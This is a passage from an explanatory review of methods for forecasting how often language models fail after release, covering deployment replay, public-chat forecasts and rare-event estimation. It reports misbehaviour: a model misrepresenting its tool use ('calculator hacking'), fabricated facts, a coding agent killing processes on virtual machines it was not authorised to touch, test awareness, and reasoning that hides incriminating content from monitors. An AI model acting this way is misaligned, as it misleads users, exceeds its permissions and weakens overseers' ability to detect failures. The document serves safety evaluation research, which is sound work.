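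That lead depends on only five cases. Three were about extremism, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so the prompts predicted no change each time. The other two were releases in which help with violent wrongdoing became less common while the hard prompts suggested an increase. Both methods missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the hard prompts did slightly better, with nine correct predictions to eight. The extremism cases do show a weakness in the hard prompts, since a test that no model fails can't forecast a change.

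The simulation also gives a rate directly, while a score on hard prompts has to be converted into one. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the formula

log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

to the three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation came closer in six of nine categories. The statistical test gave *p* = 0.047, but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

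A harder baseline to beat was to assume that each GPT-5.4 rate would equal the GPT-5.2 rate. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
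| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation foresaw that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which is the kind of warning a developer would want. But it came closer than the no-change assumption in only 11 of 20 categories. To combine the categories, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual result. If the forecast is *p* and the judge flags *k* of *n* real answers, the score is

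−[*k* log *p* + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)] / *n*

and lower is better. On average the simulation scored slightly worse than assuming no change. The test gave *p* = 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time.

This score gives more weight to common failures. Fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score more than any other category, even though the forecast for them was only 2.5 times too low, compared with 21 times for calculator hacking. A developer who cared most about rare failures might rank the methods differently. However, the simulation has little advantage in typical error either. The median error for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates, is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods.

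Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, beating the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This result is partly built into the comparison, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, over 60 cases and on a logarithmic scale, is also less impressive than it sounds. Some failures are always far more common than others, so earlier rates also correlate well with later ones. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is just under 0.9 for both the simulation and the no-change assumption.

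OpenAI registered one set of GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and another in April, after improving the replay. The model was out by April, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The April forecasts seemed to do somewhat better against the no-change assumption (*p* = 0.20) until the researchers found a copying error. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look less accurate than it was. They published the correction and all three sets of results, so readers can see how much the comparison depended on that rate.

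### Why the calculator-hacking forecast failed

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. This is fairly harmless, but it misleads users about what the model has done.

When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated audit found calculator hacking, so it could have warned OpenAI in advance. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, which means the audit has been shown to catch only one such failure, and a relatively common one.

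An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of failure. To work out how common an undetected failure could be, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit catches any new failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A failure with a true rate of 1 in 35,000, or about 0.003%, would occur 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten new kinds of failure at least this common, the chance of missing one or more of them would be at most 5%. The assumption about the audit is the weak point, because a subtle failure could occur 50 times without the auditor recognising it.

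Finding a failure was easier than forecasting its rate. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate rose to 35.2. Chance can't explain the error, because a rate of 1.7 means three or four cases in 200,000 replayed conversations, while the actual rate would have produced about 70.

To locate the error, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This lets them split the forecast error into two parts:

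forecast / actual = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first bracket compares a replay of GPT-5.4 with the real GPT-5.4 on the same kind of conversations, so any difference comes from the replay environment. The second keeps the model and environment the same and changes only whose conversations the model answers. The two errors can partly cancel, for instance if the replay makes a failure too rare but the old conversations contain too many opportunities for it.

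Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect replay, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed the problem. Calculator hacking involves misusing a browser, so it would plausibly be sensitive to how the replay presents the browser.

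This is encouraging for the method, since a developer can repair its replay software but can't know in advance what users will ask. As a precaution, a developer can replay the current model on its own conversations before forecasting the next model's failure rates, and distrust the forecast for any category in which the replay doesn't match real use.

OpenAI now publishes this check, and in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) the median replay error for the preceding model, GPT-5.5, was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old model's real rate, so the predicted percentage change is still correct if the replay halves both models' rates. Using this comparison, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would produce disallowed sexual content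 about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, in 0.07% of answers instead of 0.05%.

The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. This result would be more reassuring with evidence that the repaired replay reproduces this behavior in a model known to have it, because the earlier version of the replay nearly missed it in GPT-5.4.

Checking published forecasts after release has proved harder than making them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts but described the method as "still experimental" and sometimes significantly biased. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual failure rates. It said it would prioritize such checks in future system cards. Without them, readers have to judge the method mainly by the GPT-5.4 study.

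### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them, or contact other computers. By the time of the replay, those files and computers have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because the model could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

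Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the results of the tool calls. To keep its inventions realistic, they gave it four aids:

- the original transcript, so that it could return the same result when the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
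- read-only access to network services

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real and a simulated ending of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. However, the judge was itself a version of GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might detect differences that it missed. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged replays of its own work, it picked the simulated ending 42% of the time.

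The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that it would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of employees' real use found an increase of similar size. In one case, the user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, ended their running processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. The agreement between forecast and monitoring is good evidence for the method, though some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the task easier than forecasting from the old model's sessions alone.

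The simulation predicted an improvement in the next generation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which the monitor flagged serious unwanted actions in 34 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. In the earlier chat replays, models had shown about as little awareness as in real use. OpenAI found a similar reduction in serious flags (57%) when it counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the reduction but doesn't rule it out.

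### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use private ChatGPT conversations to repeat this work, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations. It was collected in 2023 and 2024 by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting failure rates differed from those in real use by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

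Forecasts that are off by an average factor of 2.44 can't detect most changes between one model and the next. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, the predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is more useful for telling common failures from rare ones, since rates in real use differ by factors of hundreds.

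Old conversations can also reveal new failures. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, although those conversations took place long before the behavior existed. The old messages brought out the failure because they gave the new model occasions to do arithmetic.

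WildChat is much less useful for forecasting failures involving tools and long tasks. In an analysis that added two older models, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in six such categories than in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In the main study, hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. The error grew more for some failures, such as concealing uncertainty, where the reasoning may include doubts that the answer leaves out.

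The public data does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat messages and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that searches for failures in invented scenarios. The rankings of these 11 models from the two tests were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97.

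The WildChat ranking may resemble Petri's because models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another explanation, that common faults such as poorly judged refusals might account for much of Petri's overall score. The WildChat ranking would then be of little use for predicting the rare, serious failures that Petri is meant to find. The researchers also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

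### Rare failures, new uses and hidden reasoning

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the lowest failure rate the method can estimate as about one in 200,000 messages. That limit is high for a product of this size, because a failure half as common would still happen 2,500 times in every billion messages.

With more computing power, OpenAI could replay more conversations and detect rarer failures, but detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many replays. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. To see it ten times, OpenAI would have to replay around 100 million conversations and then separate the ten real cases from the judge's false alarms.

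The forecasts also depend on people continuing to use the product as they did before. A new tool, a news event or the start of the school year can change what they ask. While a single model was in use, failure rates often varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although some of that variation may have come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions. Williams and colleagues think they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations. Even that wouldn't help if a new model's abilities attract requests that people didn't send to the old one.

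Readable reasoning matters because the judge relies on it to detect several kinds of deception. The study counts a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would therefore seem to fabricate less, even if its answers stayed the same. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so its lower count of serious flags could partly reflect failures that the monitor missed. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions would usually be detectable without the reasoning, but deliberately poor work on a safety test might look like an honest mistake.

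Williams and colleagues don't propose to replace worst-case tests. They suggest that later versions of their method could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling, but note that this would still fail if a model's new abilities created dangers that old conversations don't bring out. They recommend investing in other methods that directly target rare, severe failures.

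## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A test without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit, and lowering that limit takes a lot of testing. Even OpenAI's deployment simulation can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. To estimate smaller rates, researchers extrapolate from the inputs that come closest to failing, sample from a version of the model that fails more often and correct for the difference, or work towards severe failures in stages.

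### How many clean trials a small rate requires

Suppose a model passes *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million trials without a failure.

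A good model can easily fall short of this standard. If a model's true failure rate were one in 100 million, ten times better than required, it would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 million trials. If it failed exactly once, the tester would need about 47 million trials in total to support the same claim.

An upper limit on the failure rate may also be too loose to show whether a model has improved. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model to avoid a particular security flaw in code. Samples of 2,000 answers from before the training and 2,000 from after it typically contained no failures. Both failure rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but this didn't show whether the training had helped. Researchers needed a few hundred thousand answers to find that out by counting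 failures directly.

Measuring a small failure rate takes even more trials than showing that it is below some limit. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million trials.

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that repeated answers from one system may be correlated, which would make the limits too optimistic. Reusing prompts has a similar effect. A tester might reach 30 million trials by sending 300,000 different prompts 100 times each. If one prompt in a million always makes the model fail, there is a 74% chance that the 300,000 include no such prompt. The tester would then report a limit of one in 10 million for a model that fails ten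 times as often. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the correct limit is twice as high.

### Extrapolating from the inputs closest to failing

Two inputs that have produced only safe answers can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as one in a billion and one in 1,000. A test set without failures therefore still contains information about how close the model came to failing. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst input in a much larger set.

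They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p*. It is −2.63 for one in a million, −2.22 for one in 10,000 and 0.37 for one half. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores,

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. In a deployment of *n* queries, the worst query should be roughly a one-in-*n* case, so they set *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

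ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict things like the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of values above a threshold falls in a nearly straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern, but a particular model and set of queries may not follow it.

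Suppose a tester has 1,000 queries, and the elicitation probability is one in a million at the top 1% and one in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. The values of −log *p* are 13.8 and 9.21, so moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase in rarity will multiply it by two-thirds again.

| Number of queries | −log *p* for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
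|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.73 | 6.5% (forecast) |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the failure in about 1.7% of answers, although no query in the test had a rate close to that. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the top 0.1% figure were one in 5,000, the forecast would be 3.9%, and if it were one in 20,000, 0.6%. Using ten scores instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result still depends on which queries are in the test set.

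The 1.7% is the elicitation probability of one very bad query, not a failure rate. The same line can be used to forecast the share of queries above a chosen threshold. In this example, about one query in 2.4 billion would cause a failure at least half the time. Jones and colleagues also estimate the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment by drawing many elicitation probabilities from the forecast distribution. This chance can be high even when no single query is very likely to cause a failure.

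#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts against the results for up to 90,000 others, or more than 90,000 when forecasting the chance of any failure. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

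| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Most forecasts were useful, but a developer couldn't tell in advance which ones would be badly wrong.

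The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so this method more often overestimated it, which is the safer error.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers, but real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

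#### When the forecasts are too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes some of the error to chance, which affects all models in the same way and tends to make forecasts too high. The usual fitting method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as about a one-in-1,000 case, but on average it is rarer than that, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. An early abstract of the same work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes this bias as favourable to safety.

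The forecast will be too low if the model's worst scores rise faster than the line, and will tend to be too low if users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. Suppose one message in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail half the time. A test set of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while 100,000 messages in real use would contain about ten. No forecasting formula can correct this error if the ordinary messages carry no information about the dangerous ones.

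Schwarzer and Niekum found underestimates on real prompts as well. They took messages marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of chats, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050 others and got an answer about 60 times too low. They chose this example to show a large error, but it required extrapolating by a factor of only eight. A developer forecasting from thousands of test messages to billions of real ones must extrapolate much further.

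They change the model instead of the formula. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst cases in the large set from the small one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. A model could become more predictable by getting worse, so they allow only adjustments that would lower the risk score in question. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler version of the training, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3. The method presumably works only if the large set contains the rare kinds of input, so it is unlikely to help with inputs the developer never thought to collect.

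### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Extrapolation starts from elicitation probabilities, and small ones take a lot of compute to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without wording meant to get round the safeguards. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

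| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is the rate of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts at a request, not the share of all answers that were harmful. A request with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in that many attempts. The single answers came from a setting in which the model always picks the most likely next word, while the 10,000 were random samples, so the change of setting may explain some of the increase.

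Errors by the judge could also account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. The large differences between models suggest that these errors don't explain the whole increase, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9%.

#### How reweighting works

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They sample answers from an altered model that fails often, and give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration:

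estimated probability = (1/*k*) × sum over the harmful answers of (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Here *k* is the total number of answers sampled, including the safe ones. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000, the altered model gives them 20% of the time, and each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful, and each will count as 1/2,000 of a failure. They add up to about 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

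Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a quantity to the original's internal activity so that it is less likely to refuse. They can also blend the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, or let the altered model write only the first few words before the original takes over. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for the rest.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. But for an estimate from a limited sample to be reliable, the altered model has to produce those answers reasonably often. Suppose 90% of the original model's failures are of one kind, but the altered model almost always fails in a second way. Most samples would contain only the second kind, and the estimate would be about ten times too low. Occasionally a sample would include one failure of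 the first kind, and its enormous weight would make the estimate far too high.

In the experiments, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to leading but harmless questions. Because the comparison relied on 10,000 ordinary samples, it can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimate Phi-4's probability of answering one request harmfully at five in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting harmful answers.

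An accurate estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful rewording. Someone who measured only the original wording would have concluded that the model was safe on this subject.

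#### Extrapolating between two versions of a model

Another method, logit path extrapolation, also uses a less safe version of the model but doesn't reweight its answers. Logits are the scores that a model gives to possible next words before it converts them to probabilities. By mixing the logits of two versions, a tester can create a series of models between them. The tester measures the failure rate of the mixtures that fail often and assumes that

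log(failure rate) ≈ *c* + *s* × α

where α is the share of the less safe version in the mixture. If 20% of answers fail at α = 0.8 and 2% at α = 0.6, each step of 0.2 divides the rate by ten. The original model, at α = 0, should then fail about once in 50,000 answers.

This avoids giving a few failures enormous weights, but it assumes that the line stays straight. Reichherzer and colleagues tried a version of it on their coding model. They gradually reversed the change that safety training had made to the logits, continuing past the model as it was before safety training until failures became common. A line through four points, based on 4,096 answers in total, gave estimates within a factor of about 2.5 of the rates they had counted directly from 87 times as many answers. They admit that this was partly luck, since the straight section ended soon after the points they used.

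Their own method, ALE, needs only one point. It first finds a suitable mixture by measuring how far the word probabilities have moved from the untrained model's, which doesn't require anyone to judge the answers. It then samples 1,024 answers there and has them judged. In the coding example, 124 of them failed. Each failure also shows how quickly its own probability changes along the path, and the average over the failures gives the slope of the line. The estimated rate at another point β is

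rate(β) = rate(α\*) × exp[(β − α\*) × *s*]

where α\* is the chosen mixture and *s* is the slope there.

In October 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts and found that 37 were within a factor of three. Some of the rates were a few in 100,000. They also tested importance sampling along the same path and found that neither method was always better. When the failure was a single short expression, importance sampling with carefully chosen settings had a typical error of a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it needed about four times as many judged answers.

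Longer programs can fail in more ways, and importance sampling sometimes gave very inaccurate estimates for them. In one case with a true failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, the altered model's failures included none of the failing programs found in the direct count. Two importance-sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low, while ALE's was 31% too high. Other ALE estimates were less accurate, including one that was eight times too low and another five times too high. Running both methods on the same answers takes little extra work, and a large disagreement between them is a warning that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both can miss the same kind of failure.

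#### Reaching one in a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model instead of steering it. They adjust a copy of the original so that the rare event becomes more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original's word probabilities. The penalty is there to preserve the variety of ways in which the event can happen. Their formula for the variance of the estimate, as a fraction of the true probability squared, shows why both parts matter:

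relative variance = (1/*N*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*]

*N* is the number of samples, *r* is how often the event happens in the altered model, and *D* measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failures. If *r* is one half and *D* is zero, 100 samples give a standard error of 10%. Directly sampling an event with a probability of one in a billion would take about 100 billion samples to reach the same standard error.

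Real altered models are much less even than this, but they can still save a lot of computation. For events rarer than one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times over direct sampling, including the computation used to train the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate, their 95th-percentile error on the small model GPT-2 was a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude), which is crude but would be enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

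In most of these events, a particular word appeared in a short passage. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely, which is nearly impossible for harmful behaviour at such low rates. Training was also easier because raising the probability of a known word is simple. For an agent that deletes important data, they suggest training the copy to issue delete commands more often, because every such failure requires one. This might work, but a developer would have to know what the failure involves before searching for it.

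### Choosing inputs that are likely to fail

Importance sampling can also vary the inputs. Kim and colleagues wanted to measure very high reliability on easy tasks, such as the 99.999% success rate (one failure in 100,000) that engineers call "five nines". They turned primary-school arithmetic problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions per template. To reduce random errors, they asked the model each question several times and took the majority answer.

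The remaining failures clustered on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the ratio included a single cup of water, which the model tended to convert unnecessarily into teaspoons.

This clustering lets a tester save effort. The tester first chooses all values equally often, notes which ones appear in failures, and chooses those more often in the next round. The tester then weights each failure by its input's probability under the original equal choice divided by its probability under the new one. Some inputs are still drawn from the original distribution to avoid missing other failures entirely.

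In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than equal sampling for the same precision with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The gain was smaller when failures were more scattered. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one template, it was less than fourfold with four votes per question and 16-fold with 16 votes. The method also revealed differences between models whose accuracy would round to 99.9% or better. On the same template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time and gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254%.

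These rates are still well short of the five nines in the paper's title. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template that had too few failures for a reliable comparison. The search also cannot start learning until it finds its first failures, so it works best for failures that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

### Working towards severe failures in stages

Some failures have degrees. An answer can be somewhat too long or enormously too long, and a tester can use the milder cases to find the severe ones. RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, divides a rare event into a series of more common steps:

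P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(severe, given the last level)

The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the most extreme answers. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, keeping a change only if the new answer is at least as extreme as the least extreme of the 100. Once this has produced a new set of 1,000 prompts, the process repeats. Each completed round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

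For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested at medium reasoning effort to estimate how often its answers reach at least 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The top tenth of the first set of answers had at least 492 tokens, and the top tenths of the next two sets had at least 1,022 and 2,243. In the final set, 23.3% reached 6,000. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.33 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, while the same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced less than one such answer on average.

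RareTrap needs a severity measure with intermediate values. If a judge returned only "safe" or "harmful", RareTrap couldn't tell which safe answers were closest to harm. It also works only if small changes to a prompt can lead from mild cases to severe ones. If the severe failures came from an entirely different kind of prompt, the search could settle in the wrong region and give an estimate that was much too low. The average of five RareTrap runs fell within the margin of error in all four comparisons with direct sampling. The paper doesn't claim accuracy for much rarer events, for which it had no direct counts.

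RareTrap's main limitation is its prompts. The method requires a distribution with known probabilities, so it generates 40-token strings by a fixed mathematical procedure based on a small language model's vocabulary. Users seldom send anything like these strings, and using a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The paper therefore presents its results as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

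Staged or guided searches can also explore a model's outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports using 8 million generated texts to study properties with an estimated probability of one in a hundred trillion. The method repeatedly revises part of a text and favours revisions that raise a chosen score. Angell and colleagues note that the experiments measured readability in a model trained on children's stories, so the results don't show how well the method would find dangerous behaviour. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on events with known probabilities below about one in 100,000, it found none. They suspect that small revisions rarely lead from an ordinary text to an isolated group of unusual ones.

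### What each estimate applies to

The methods answer different questions, so their estimates aren't interchangeable.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Inputs | Word probabilities, or many answers to each input | The worst inputs in a larger set like the test set |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | The model's weights | The elicitation probability of one input |
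| Logit path extrapolation and ALE | Outputs | Word probabilities from two versions of the model | The failure rate on a fixed prompt |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Outputs | The weights, and the means to train a copy | The probability of an event after a fixed prompt |
| Five-nines measurement (Kim and colleagues) | Inputs | Answers only | The failure rate if every version of a template is equally common |
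| RareTrap | Inputs | Answers only | The failure rate on artificially generated prompts |

Outsiders who can only send messages to a closed model are mostly limited to the last two methods, or to extrapolation from many repeated samples. Developers can use all the methods, and they also have the real conversations that would make the estimates relevant to users.

None of the published experiments produced a failure rate for real use. Jones and colleagues come closest in principle, because a developer could apply their method to a random sample of real messages, but a model wrote the queries they used. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to realistic everyday prompts but haven't yet done so. A developer could draw 10,000 real messages, estimate each one's elicitation probability by importance sampling, and average the results.

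Such an average would be good at detecting failures that are spread thinly over ordinary traffic. If half of all messages had an elicitation probability of two in a million, a sample of 10,000 would include about 5,000 of them, and importance sampling could measure a risk that direct counting would almost certainly miss. The average would be much worse at detecting failures concentrated in rare messages. If one message in 500,000 made the model fail half the time, the sample would have a 98% chance of containing no such message, and better estimates for the other messages wouldn't help. The developer would have to search for the dangerous kind of message, and then measure separately how often users send it.

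## Repairing a failure and checking the repair

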